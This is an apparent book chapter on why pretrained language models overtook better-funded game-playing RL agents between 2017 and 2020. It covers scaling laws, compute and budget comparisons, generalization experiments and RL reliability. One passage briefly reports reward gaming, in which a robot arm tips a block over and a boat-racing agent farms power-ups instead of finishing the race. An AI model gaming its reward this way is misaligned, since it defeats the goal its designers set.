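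Google responded in October with *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which changed the training task. The training program picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of them, and trained the network to recover the originals from the words on both sides. In "The kettle is ___, so make the tea", the words after the gap help to fill it, but a model that reads only from left to right cannot use them. BERT set records on 11 tasks and raised the GLUE score to 80.5. A version the same size as GPT-1 averaged 79.6 on the GLUE tasks, compared with GPT-1's 75.1, but BERT had trained on Wikipedia as well as books, so reading in both directions may not explain the whole difference.

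BERT is poorly suited to writing text from left to right because it was trained to use the words on both sides of a missing word. That drawback was easy to overlook in 2018, when both teams judged their models mainly by scores after fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, every task still needed its own labelled examples, usually thousands of them, and its own copy of the weights. But every copy of GPT-1 or BERT started from the same pretrained weights, whereas each of DQN's Atari networks had started from random weights.

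### Tasks without fine-tuning: GPT-2

In a side experiment to find out why pretraining helped, the GPT-1 team had also given the model tasks without any fine-tuning. To classify a review, for instance, they checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "very positive" or "very negative" as the continuation. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* describes the discovery that models could work this way as gradual and "somewhat accidental".

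In 2019, Radford, Wu and colleagues made learning tasks from ordinary text the main subject of their GPT-2 paper, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They observed that a general system needs to know which task to perform as well as what to perform it on, and that ordinary text can supply both. The web is full of accidental demonstrations of tasks. One page in the training data quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and somewhat prefers the French "parfum". To predict many passages like that one, a network has to learn some translation.

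GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on about 8 million web pages that users of Reddit had linked to and upvoted. The team gave it a range of tasks with no fine-tuning at all, and the results varied a great deal:

- **Reading comprehension.** GPT-2 scored 55 on a test where people score 89. That matched or beat three of four comparison systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions.
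- **Summaries.** The team prompted for a summary by adding "TL;DR:" after a news article. The output barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Without the prompt the score fell by 6.4 points, so the model was at least responding to the request.
- **Translation from French.** It scored 11.5 on a standard scale, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without translated examples. The team had tried to remove all French pages from the training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.
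- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly.

The team concluded that this was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes. Encouragingly, performance generally improved with size across the four models they had trained, the smallest of which had 117 million parameters. The largest model answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest, and even it had not learned all it could from its training text.

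### What ten times the compute bought

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues measured the trend by training Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. The loss followed power laws, in which each tenfold increase in a resource cuts the loss by the same proportion.

| Resource | Law | Effect of ten times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, N | L ∝ N^−0.076 | Loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens, D | L ∝ D^−0.095 | Loss falls 20% |
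| Compute, C | L ∝ C^−0.050 | Loss falls 11% |

The first two laws hold when the other resource is plentiful. The third assumes that the developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more data. Measured in petaflop/s-days, it reads

L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

One petaflop/s-day of compute gives a loss of 2.66, ten give 2.37, and a hundred give 2.11. The first tenfold increase lowers perplexity from about 14 to about 11, where a perplexity of 11 is equivalent to an even choice among 11 tokens. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the loss takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

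According to the same study, the best way to use ten times the compute was to train a model about five times larger on about twice as much data. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain the scaling laws, and they knew the trends had to end because some of what people write is unpredictable. Their equations contradict each other when extended far enough. They estimated that this happens at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute and a loss of 1.7, though the compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also treats such laws as local fits to data, with slopes that can differ between settings.

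### GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

Within months, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested the law on a larger scale in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models on 300 billion tokens each. The largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The loss stayed close to the power law over another hundredfold increase in compute.

GPT-3 also made it practical to specify a task by putting examples in the prompt. The user writes a few solved examples, such as English sentences each followed by a French translation, and then adds an English sentence without one. The model continues the pattern by supplying the translation. Its weights do not change, so it retains nothing from the examples once they are removed from the prompt. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens usually had room for 10 to 100 examples. The team called this use of examples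 few-shot learning, and called using only an instruction zero-shot.

| Test (% correct) | No examples | One example | Several examples | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| Ending of a story (StoryCloze) | 83.2 | 84.7 | 87.7 | 91.8 |
| Next step in a scene (HellaSwag) | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 | 85.6 |
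| Search-style questions (Natural Questions) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

The first row shows that a set of completed examples can make a task's format clear. In LAMBADA the missing word always ends the passage, but nothing in the passage indicates this, so a language model may start a longer continuation. One example was not enough, and GPT-3 scored slightly lower with it than with none.

Brown and colleagues used puzzles that are unlikely to appear on the web to test whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks from the prompt or recognising similar ones from its training. When they put a stray symbol between the letters of a word and asked for the original, GPT-3 succeeded 8% of the time with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with many. It almost never managed to reverse a word spelled backwards. With examples in the prompt, it got 80% of three-digit additions right and about 10% of five-digit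 ones. The team searched its training data for the 2,000 three-digit test problems and found only 17. They left open whether the model was learning or recognising tasks, and these results fit a mixture of the two.

GPT-3 could also write short news articles that people could hardly tell from real ones. The team showed about 80 Americans a mix of real articles and articles by GPT-3, each around 200 words long, and asked which were which. The readers were right 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When a deliberately bad model replaced GPT-3, readers were right 86% of the time.

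### The correction of 2022

Developers followed Kaplan and colleagues' advice to use extra compute mainly to train larger models. By 2022 the largest models had over 500 billion parameters, yet most had trained on about the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found, from training over 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters, that this was a mistake and that model size and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about 3.2 times larger on about 3.2 times as much text.

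The disagreement came partly from how training was scheduled. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights as a run goes on, and the result is best when this schedule matches the run's length. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule length for all their models and estimated the effect of shorter training from losses partway through. Those losses were higher than short runs with matching schedules would have produced, and Hoffmann and colleagues argue that this helped tilt the advice towards larger models. Many of the earlier models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

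Hoffmann and colleagues tested their claim at full scale. DeepMind's existing model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run because it was a quarter of the size.

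Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single comparison at large scale. One of their three methods gave an exponent for model size with a range of just 0.454 to 0.455. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the data, challenges that method's estimates and intervals. The work led to a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more tokens than it recommends, because small models cost less to run.

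### Why a smooth curve mattered to funders

A laboratory can usually afford to train its largest model only once. When a bug left some test questions in GPT-3's training data, Brown and colleagues could not retrain the model because of the cost. Anyone paying for such a run wants to know beforehand what it will produce.

Scaling laws let a laboratory estimate, at low cost, the loss of a model it had not yet trained. It could train a series of small models, plot their losses and extend the line. In one of their methods, Hoffmann and colleagues used runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP to choose the best model size for a budget about 190 times larger, and Chinchilla's results supported the choice. OpenAI's victory over the Dota 2 champions gave funders no comparable estimate of what ten times the compute would achieve at a different task. Scaling laws therefore made research spending somewhat less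 of a gamble, but their influence on funding is an inference, because none of these papers documents an investor's reasoning.

Scaling laws made only part of the outcome predictable, because they predict loss and not abilities. The version of GPT-3 with 13 billion parameters got two-digit addition and subtraction right only about half the time. The full model got every two-digit addition right, and nothing in the smooth loss curve had indicated that jump. People who tried to forecast abilities directly also did poorly. In 2021, a group of 73 forecasters expected the best MMLU score to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. Chinchilla had passed both figures by March 2022. Funders could count on a lower loss but had to guess what abilities it would bring, and in these years the guesses tended to be too low.

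### When the overtaking happened, and where it did not

The date depends on the measure. By the range of tasks a single model can do, text prediction overtook the agents in May 2020. GPT-3 was tested on more than two dozen datasets with one set of weights, while DeepMind's Atari agent had needed a separate network for each of 49 games. One could argue for 2019, when GPT-2 already attempted many tasks, though it did most of them badly.

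GPT-3 could do many tasks, but it was not yet the best at each of them. Hoffmann and colleagues report that it scored 46.8% on the high-school questions in RACE with examples in the prompt, while GPT-1 had scored 57.4% two years earlier after fine-tuning. The measure of breadth also favours language models because it counts only tasks that can be written as text, which excludes physical tasks such as turning a cube with robot fingers. Kaplan and colleagues thought that text covers the vast majority of reasoning tasks.

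Measured by use in products, text prediction led from October 2019, when Google announced that its search engine was using BERT. OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Use by the general public grew rapidly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which had been further trained on human feedback, in November 2022. The five famous agents, meanwhile, remained research demonstrations.

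It is harder to date when the leading laboratories changed their priorities, but author lists give some indication. Christopher Berner, listed first on OpenAI's Dota 2 paper, also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper a few months later. Oriol Vinyals, who led the work on AlphaStar, was a senior author on the Chinchilla paper in 2022, a year after DeepMind built Gopher. These moves suggest a shift around 2020 at OpenAI and in 2021 or 2022 at DeepMind. These dates are rougher than the others because author lists show where particular people went, not how a laboratory divided its budget.

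Between 2019 and 2022, language models replaced the agents as the favored route to general ability, without surpassing them at the games they had been trained to play. No language model of 2020 could have given AlphaGo Zero a serious game of Go or held AlphaStar's place on the StarCraft II ladder. GPT-3 accepted only text, so it could not process the images on a game screen. The agents could not attempt the language tests either, so there was never a direct contest between the two.

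## How large was the agents' investment advantage?

Agents and language models never took the same tests, but both needed computers, money and staff, so we can at least compare the resources they used. The argument starts from the premise that agents received more investment. The size of that advantage depends mainly on whether we count the games that agents play against themselves, and whether we compare agents with pretraining alone or with all language research.

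### Training compute

The FLOP figures below come from Epoch AI's table of AI models, which runs to September 2025. Dividing them by 8.64 × 10^19 converts them to petaflop/s-days.

| System | Kind | Published | FLOP | Petaflop/s-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Agent | December 2013 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 0.00003 |
| AlphaGo Zero | Agent | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10^20 | 7.5 |
| GPT-1 | Language model | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10^19 | 0.21 |
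| BERT (large version) | Language model | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 3.2 |
| GPT-2 | Language model | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 22 |
| AlphaStar | Agent | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,270 |
| OpenAI Five | Agent | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10^22 | 780 |
| Meena, a Google chatbot | Language model | January 2020 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1,270 |
| GPT-3 | Language model | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 3,590 |

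On these figures, agents had their clearest lead in 2019, when AlphaStar used 58 times as much compute as GPT-2 and OpenAI Five used 35 times as much. Epoch AI expects its most reliable estimates to be right within a factor of three. Even if the estimate for OpenAI Five were three times too high and the one for GPT-2 three times too low, OpenAI Five would still have used about four times as much compute as GPT-2.

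In October 2019, a week before DeepMind published AlphaStar's final results, Google released T5, a larger language model than GPT-2 that learned mainly by filling gaps in web text. T5 used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about half as much as OpenAI Five and a third as much as AlphaStar. Differences that small are within the error of the estimates. Three months later Meena matched AlphaStar's compute, and in May 2020 GPT-3 used 2.8 times as much as AlphaStar. The compute used to train OpenAI's largest language model had grown 17,000-fold in two years.

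Agents had no lead at the start of the period either. Seq2Seq, a Google translation network from 2014, used thousands of times as much compute as DQN, according to both Epoch's figures and OpenAI's 2018 analysis. The agents' big training runs began with AlphaGo in late 2015.

### The cost of self-play

*Compute-intensive models*, a version of Epoch's data from early 2025, puts AlphaGo Zero's compute at 3.41 × 10^23 FLOP, about 525 times the newer figure. By the older estimate, AlphaGo Zero used slightly more compute than GPT-3 and 19,000 times as much as GPT-1. By the newer one, it used 36 times as much as GPT-1 and about twice as much as BERT.

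Some arithmetic suggests that the difference is self-play. AlphaGo Zero's larger network had 46.4 million weights, and the program applied nearly all of them at each of the 361 points on the board. With one multiplication and one addition each time, evaluating a single position took about

46.4 × 10^6 × 361 × 2 ≈ 3.4 × 10^10 FLOP

The program played 29 million games of about 211 moves each, and ran about 1,600 simulations before every move. If each simulation required one evaluation, the cost of playing was

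29 × 10^6 × 211 × 1,600 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP

That is close to the older figure. Learning from a position takes about three times as much compute as evaluating it. The games contained 6.1 billion positions, so learning from each of them once would take

6.1 × 10^9 × 3 × 3.4 × 10^10 ≈ 6.2 × 10^20 FLOP

which is close to the newer figure. The newer figure therefore appears to cover the learning and omit the playing, which accounted for more than 99% of the total.

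Epoch's entry for AlphaZero, a successor that also learned chess and shogi, fits this explanation. DeepMind used 5,064 processors for it, compared with 64 for BERT, yet AlphaZero's compute in the table is less than half of BERT's.

An estimate of investment should include the computation used to play the games, because DeepMind had to provide the chips for it. Someone who wants to know how much a network learned from may prefer to leave it out. The older entry allows 0.8 seconds per move, or 4.9 billion seconds in total, which is equivalent to about 1,400 copies of the program running without a break for the 40 days of training. A language model's developers don't have to provide chips to produce its training text, since other people have already written it.

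Whether self-play is counted also affects a well-known estimate of computing growth in these years. OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017, doubling every 3.4 months. The AlphaGo Zero figure must include self-play, because without it AlphaGo Zero used only about 1,400 times as much compute as AlexNet. The OpenAI worked example with the most compute would then be a Google translation system from 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days.

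Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) found slower growth than OpenAI had. It covered more than 120 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15 or so, and estimated that training compute doubled about every six months. It also identified a separate group of unusually large training runs, starting in 2015 or 2016, that used 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as the main trend would predict. Large companies were behind these runs. Part of the agents' apparent advantage therefore came from the wealth of the companies that trained them, which also trained large networks for translation and image recognition.

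In the forum post *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, alexlyzhov (2021) estimated that the compute used in the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Even GPT-3 did not clearly use more compute than AlphaGo Zero, if self-play is included.

### How far estimates for one agent can differ

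Estimating AlphaStar's compute depends heavily on reading its developer's description correctly. Three estimates in the comments on the same post differ by a factor of 40.

The highest estimate, 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, assumes that DeepMind trained 600 agents for 14 days each, using 16 of Google's TPU chips per agent at half their top speed. alexlyzhov thought this came from misreading DeepMind's first announcement, in which the 14 days covered the whole league. Most of the 600 agents were frozen past versions that no longer needed training.

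alexlyzhov's own estimate was 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP. It used the figures from the later paper, with 12 agents in training for 44 days on 32 TPUs each, and assumed that the hardware ran at a third of its top speed. Robi Rahman replied that this confused single chips with the boards that hold several of them, and that the right figure was 6 × 10^22.

Epoch's current table gives 1.1 × 10^23, which is between the two lower estimates. Only the highest estimate puts AlphaStar's compute above GPT-3's, by a factor of nearly eight, and it rests on the least plausible reading. Even the lowest is about 30 times GPT-2's compute, so the agents were ahead of GPT-2 in 2019 whichever estimate is right.

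### Which approach reached 10^23 FLOP first

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, April 2024) listed the 81 models known to have used more than 10^23 FLOP. The first two were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, both from 2017, and each used more than ten times as much compute as any model before them. The first language model on the list was Meena, in January 2020, followed by GPT-3 in May. Of the 81 models, 69 were language models and another five combined language with images. The list contained no game-playing system later than 2017.

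Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) listed 221 large-scale models as of October 2024, of which 198 were language models. The counts for the early years are less reliable. Rahman and colleagues give the number of large-scale models in 2020 as 11 in one place and two in another, while the October page gives five.

The order in which models passed 10^23 FLOP also depends on how self-play compute is counted. In Epoch's current table, both AlphaGo programs fall well below that threshold, and AlphaStar becomes the first model above it. A game-playing agent still comes first, but the lead over Meena shrinks from AlphaGo Zero's 27 months to AlphaStar's three.

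### Money

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 for £400 million, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google's DeepMind swallows £1.1bn in funding as losses mount* (2020), or around $600 million, according to CFO magazine. This was a high price for a company of DeepMind's size. In its accounts for 2013, the year of the first Atari paper, DeepMind (2014) reported £32 million in cash and a loss of £6.6 million.

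DeepMind's spending then grew rapidly. The table combines figures from BNN Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind takes on billion-dollar debt and loses $572 million*, Business Insider, The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* and BusinessLIVE, which all drew on the company's annual filings.

| £ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff costs | 200 | 398 | 468 |
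| Revenue | 54 | 103 | 266 |
| Loss | 302 | 470 | 477 |

Staff costs almost doubled in 2017, so they must have been a little over £100 million in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The Standard includes other related costs in its staff figures for 2018 and 2019.

The losses add up to £1.25 billion over three years, but they understate what DeepMind spent. According to its 2019 accounts, DeepMind's turnover was payment for research from other companies in Alphabet, the group that also owns Google. These payments covered part of DeepMind's costs, and the losses were what remained. Administrative expenses are a better guide to total spending, and they rose from £568 million in 2018 to £717 million in 2019.

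DeepMind (2021) reported a profit of £44 million in the following year's accounts. It still earned its income by providing research to the group, so its profit or loss depended largely on what the group chose to pay.

In 2019 an Irish subsidiary of Google also waived repayment of £1.1 billion in loans and interest. The waiver reflects the group's commitment, but adding it to the losses would count the same money twice, because the loans had paid for earlier spending.

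OpenAI was far smaller than DeepMind. It reported programme expenses of $28.5 million for 2017 in its *Form 990*, the return that US non-profits file with the tax authorities. DeepMind spent about nine times that amount on staff alone, at the exchange rate of the time. Computing for research was only part of OpenAI's expenses, and its budget had to cover both Dota 2 and the language research that led to GPT-1, which was trained on eight processors.

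These totals are large compared with the price of a single training run. OpenAI estimated in 2018 that the hardware for the largest runs cost a few million dollars to buy, and less when spread over the hardware's useful life. alexlyzhov cites a range of $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3. At $12 million per run, DeepMind's administrative expenses for 2019 would have paid for more than 70 GPT-3 training runs. Most of DeepMind's funding advantage was in spending on staff.

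### People

The number of authors on a paper is a crude measure of a project's size, because laboratories differ in whom they credit, but the differences here are large. GPT-1 and BERT had four authors each and GPT-2 had six. OpenAI's Dota 2 paper had 25, and the AlphaStar paper had 42. GPT-3 had 31, so language modelling caught up in staff at about the same time as in compute. Christopher Berner, Scott Gray, Christopher Hesse and Ilya Sutskever worked on Dota 2 before GPT-3 and are authors of both papers.

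DeepMind as a whole had about 700 employees in 2017, according to its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and around 1,000 by the end of 2020. No single group working on pretraining in 2018 was close to that size.

Across the whole field, however, agents probably did not have more researchers. For 2018, Epoch's table includes about 20 language systems and only three agents. Many of the language systems were small networks from universities and from companies such as IBM, Salesforce and Samsung. The table leaves out most published research, but it gives a rough indication, suggesting that agent research consisted of a few large projects and language research of many small ones.

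### What language research got from elsewhere

One objection to the first step is that the totals in DeepMind's accounts cover all of its work. In 2018 a spokeswoman told Business Insider that DeepMind's turnover mostly reflected work for Google, such as using AI to cool its server warehouses and improving Google Assistant. DeepMind also had a healthcare business, and gave £8.1 million to universities in 2017. Epoch's table includes DeepMind's speech generator WaveNet, its protein-folding system AlphaFold and two language models it developed with the University of Oxford. Treating the whole budget as investment in agents would therefore exaggerate their share, but it is unclear by how much.

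Investment in language research went beyond training GPT-1 and BERT. Epoch estimates that training Google's 2016 translation system took 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, more than three times as much as the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and about 370 times as much as GPT-1.

This estimate is rough. OpenAI based it on a research version that trained for nine days on 96 graphics chips and used about 2.5 petaflop/s-days. The production system learned from 100 to 1,000 times as much data but went through it once instead of ten times, so it needed 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI used a middle value of about 32. The true figure could be anywhere from 25 to 250 petaflop/s-days, but even 25 is about what GPT-2 used more than two years later.

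The translation system learned from pairs of sentences in two languages, and Google paid for it to get better translations, so it doesn't count as an investment in pretraining. But research on translation produced the Transformer, the network design used in GPT-1 and BERT. The original Transformer took only 0.089 petaflop/s-days to train. Google published the design, so OpenAI could use it without paying for the research behind it.

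Google also had commercial reasons to buy chips. OpenAI observed in 2018 that most neural-network computing still went into running finished models rather than training new ones. A company with popular products could therefore afford many more chips than research alone would justify, and use some of them for training. Google could use BERT in search, but it had no comparable product for an agent that played StarCraft.

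The largest subsidy to pretraining was the text. For GPT-3, OpenAI started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 41 monthly collections of web pages and filtered it down to 570 gigabytes. People had written those pages for other reasons, and no laboratory's budget includes the cost of writing them. AlphaGo Zero's developers had to generate their training data on their own chips, which cost several hundred times as much as learning from it. Comparing budgets therefore makes pretraining look cheaper than it would have been if developers had paid for their data.

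Agent research also benefited from work that others had already done. Game companies had spent years developing StarCraft II and Dota 2, and AlphaStar was first trained to imitate games that people had played for fun. But each of these resources helped with only one game, whereas web text covered nearly every subject people write about.

### Where the advantage holds

If self-play is counted, the largest agent training runs from 2017 to 2019 used more compute than any in language research. AlphaGo Zero used about 50 times as much as Google's translation system. If only learning is counted, no agent passed the translation system until 2019. Agents led language-model pretraining by either measure until T5 narrowed the gap in October 2019, and the agent teams were several times larger than the pretraining teams.

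The evidence on money is weaker. DeepMind clearly had a much bigger budget than OpenAI, but its accounts do not separate agents from its other research, and they do not include Google's spending on translation and search. It is therefore unclear whether agents received more money in total than language research.

The first step of the argument therefore holds in a narrower form. From 2017 to 2019, the leading agent projects had far more computing power and larger teams than the GPT projects that overtook them. That advantage was gone by May 2020, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive training runs yet. But pretraining's early successes took little computing power. GPT-1 set records on nine datasets in 2018 with about a fifth of a petaflop/s-day.

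## Why did the better-funded approach lose?

The agents' larger budgets produced victories, but these led to little outside the games. One explanation is that the agents lacked the broad knowledge and habits that pretraining supplies and that trial and error builds too slowly. Another is that their developers chose the wrong tasks, since few people need a program that plays StarCraft.

Agents trained from scratch on useful work should have succeeded if the problem was the choice of tasks. If the problem was the lack of pretraining, they should have failed, but done much better at the same work once pretrained. OpenAI tried agents on web pages in 2016, and in 2022 it directly compared agents with and without pretraining in the game Minecraft.

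### How much a reward can teach

The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* compares most RL to learning a board game from a friend who tells you which moves are legal but not how to win. After several weeks and thousands of games, you might barely manage to win.

Information theory puts a ceiling on how fast such learning can go. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If an agent wins with probability p, the result of a game carries on average

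H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to 0.08 bits for an agent that wins one game in a hundred. A Dota 2 match involves about 20,000 actions, so its result carries at most 0.00005 bits per action.

A language model gets a correction at every token. GPT-2 chose among about 50,000 tokens, so each one could carry up to log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, though it usually carries far less because much text is predictable. In the earlier example, the five tokens of "The kettle is boiling." had a total score of 13.41, or 19.3 bits after dividing by ln 2 (0.693). The result of an evenly matched game of Dota 2 carries one bit, so those five tokens carried more information than the results of 19 such games.

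Over a whole training run, the results of AlphaGo Zero's 29 million games provided at most 29 million bits, one per game. The scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts a loss of about 2.5 bits per token at GPT-3's compute. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens therefore carried roughly 760 billion bits, about 26,000 times as many.

No network stores all of this. In the Karpathy interview, Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter language model Llama 3 can store only about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text. That is still 1,400 times the most information a Dota 2 result can provide per action.

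The two signals also provide different information. When a model fails to predict "Neil", the training text supplies the right answer. A reward only evaluates the action the agent tried. If an agent playing Breakout moves the bat left and misses the ball, it still has to find out whether moving right would have worked.

OpenAI Five's shaped reward, which could change at any step, reduces the contrast. If the reward at each step distinguished only two equally likely outcomes, a match could carry 20,000 bits instead of one. The maximum information per token would then be about 16 times the maximum per action, instead of about 300,000 times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) gives Dota 2 as an example of a game whose quick, frequent rewards make learning easier. But part of the extra information in the shaped reward came from the people who chose the rewards.

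The number of bits in a training signal limits how much a model can learn from it, but doesn't measure how useful that learning is. A page of random letters, for example, carries more bits than a page of physics. Counting bits therefore helps to explain why agents learned slowly, but not why their skills were so narrow.

### Skills on unfamiliar levels

Researchers usually trained and tested Atari agents on the same game, so a score cannot show whether an agent has learned a skill or memorised a course. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) built a simple platform game, CoinRun, to tell the difference. A character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, and hitting an obstacle ends the attempt. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent on some and test it on others.

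The team trained agents on sets of different sizes for 256 million steps each and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents completed. The older network uses DQN's design, and the deeper one uses a later design.

| Levels in training | Older network, training levels | Older network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
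|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 500 levels, the older network failed on nearly three in ten new ones, although every level had the same goal and rules. With an unlimited supply of levels, the gap in performance between training levels and new ones almost disappeared, but by then the agent had seen about two million. On mazes, which were harder still, an agent trained on 1,000 solved 92% of those and 68% of new ones, and it took 64,000 mazes to reduce the gap to about one percentage point.

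A year later, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the test to 16 games, the Procgen benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels of a game before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. In another experiment, agents played the levels in a fixed order and had to complete each one before moving on, roughly as in Atari training. They became competent at the first several levels in most games, but when the researchers shuffled the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing general.

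These results partly support the view that the tasks were at fault. Agents trained on varied levels learned more general skills, so agents' narrowness came partly from the games researchers had chosen. Larger networks also helped. When Cobbe and colleagues made a network two and four times as wide, which multiplied its parameters by about 4 and 16, it learned faster and did better on new levels. The trend resembles the one in language models, though on a much smaller scale. But these agents were tested on new levels of a familiar game, which is much easier than a new game.

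Evidence on whether agents can carry skills over to new tasks is mixed. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) tested agents on unfamiliar levels of Sonic the Hedgehog. Pretraining an agent on other Sonic levels nearly doubled its score after fine-tuning. People still did much better after practicing for two hours on the training levels and one hour on each test level. The agents had 18 hours on each test level.

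Training on other games can also make it harder to learn a new one. *Research Directions*, a set of slides from game programmer John Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, gives the example of Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many tasks at once. Fine-tuning Gato on a new game worked less well than learning the game from scratch. The slides also report that networks pretrained to recognise photographs transfer poorly to reinforcement learning. Pretraining therefore helps only when what it covers is relevant to the task.

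### Unreliable training runs

Money spent on deep RL also bought less than it seemed to, because the same experiment could give very different results. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated two-legged robot to run. They repeated the training ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the chance events in training. They then split the results into two groups of five and compared the averages. The averages differed so much that, by a standard test, identical methods would produce a gap at least that large 0.16% of the time.

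Many published comparisons relied on five runs or fewer. The experiment shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. The choice of implementation also mattered. Three implementations of one algorithm, with the same size of network, earned average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task.

Irpan, who was working on robotics at Google, describes similar trouble with a much easier task, balancing a pendulum. Three of his ten runs failed, and he still counted the program as working. He also calculates that one of the best Atari agents of 2017 needed about 83 hours of play to match human performance on the median game, whereas most people pick up an Atari game within minutes.

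Irpan also complains that it is hard to write a reward that produces the desired behaviour. One research group rewarded a robot arm for raising the underside of a block, and the arm learned to tip the block over. In a boat-racing game, an agent earned more points by collecting power-ups than by finishing the race. Pretraining avoids this step because the target is always the next token of the text. When Irpan looked for practical uses of deep RL in early 2018, the best he found were two Google projects, one to save power in data centres and one to design neural networks.

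Tessler, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, replied two years later that researchers had tackled most of these problems. He cited methods that learn from less experience, methods that replace a written reward with people's preferences, and agents that cope with unfamiliar settings. Irpan's list therefore describes 2018 better than 2020. But finding a first reward in a large world remained difficult, as OpenAI's Minecraft agents showed in 2022.

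### Universe and the attempt at useful work

In December 2016 OpenAI tried to give agents more varied and useful tasks. *Universe* (2016) announced software that let an agent use a computer as a person does, by looking at the screen and operating a virtual keyboard and mouse. The first release had about a thousand environments, including Flash games, web-browser tasks and the driving game GTA V. The eighty small browser tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI had also begun work on real websites, where an agent would have to search for a flight matching given details.

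The goal was a single agent that could use its experience of some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly. Ilya Sutskever told MIT Technology Review that the platform's most important product would be general-purpose algorithms, which could be applied to robotics and language. In *Issue 19* of his newsletter, Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI, suggested that the strategic contest in AI was now about environments and computation rather than static datasets (Clark, 2016). But within four years, OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a static dataset of web text.

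Some early results were good. One agent learned in an hour to play Pong at four times normal speed and scored 17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while people playing at that speed scored −11. But in April 2018 OpenAI wrote that it had not been able to get good results from Universe, and released Gym Retro, a replacement built around classic video games.

OpenAI blamed the software. Universe's environments did not wait for the agent and ran only in real time, so nobody could speed up training by running them faster. They were also unreliable, because Universe often had to read a game's score from the screen. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games came with a reward.

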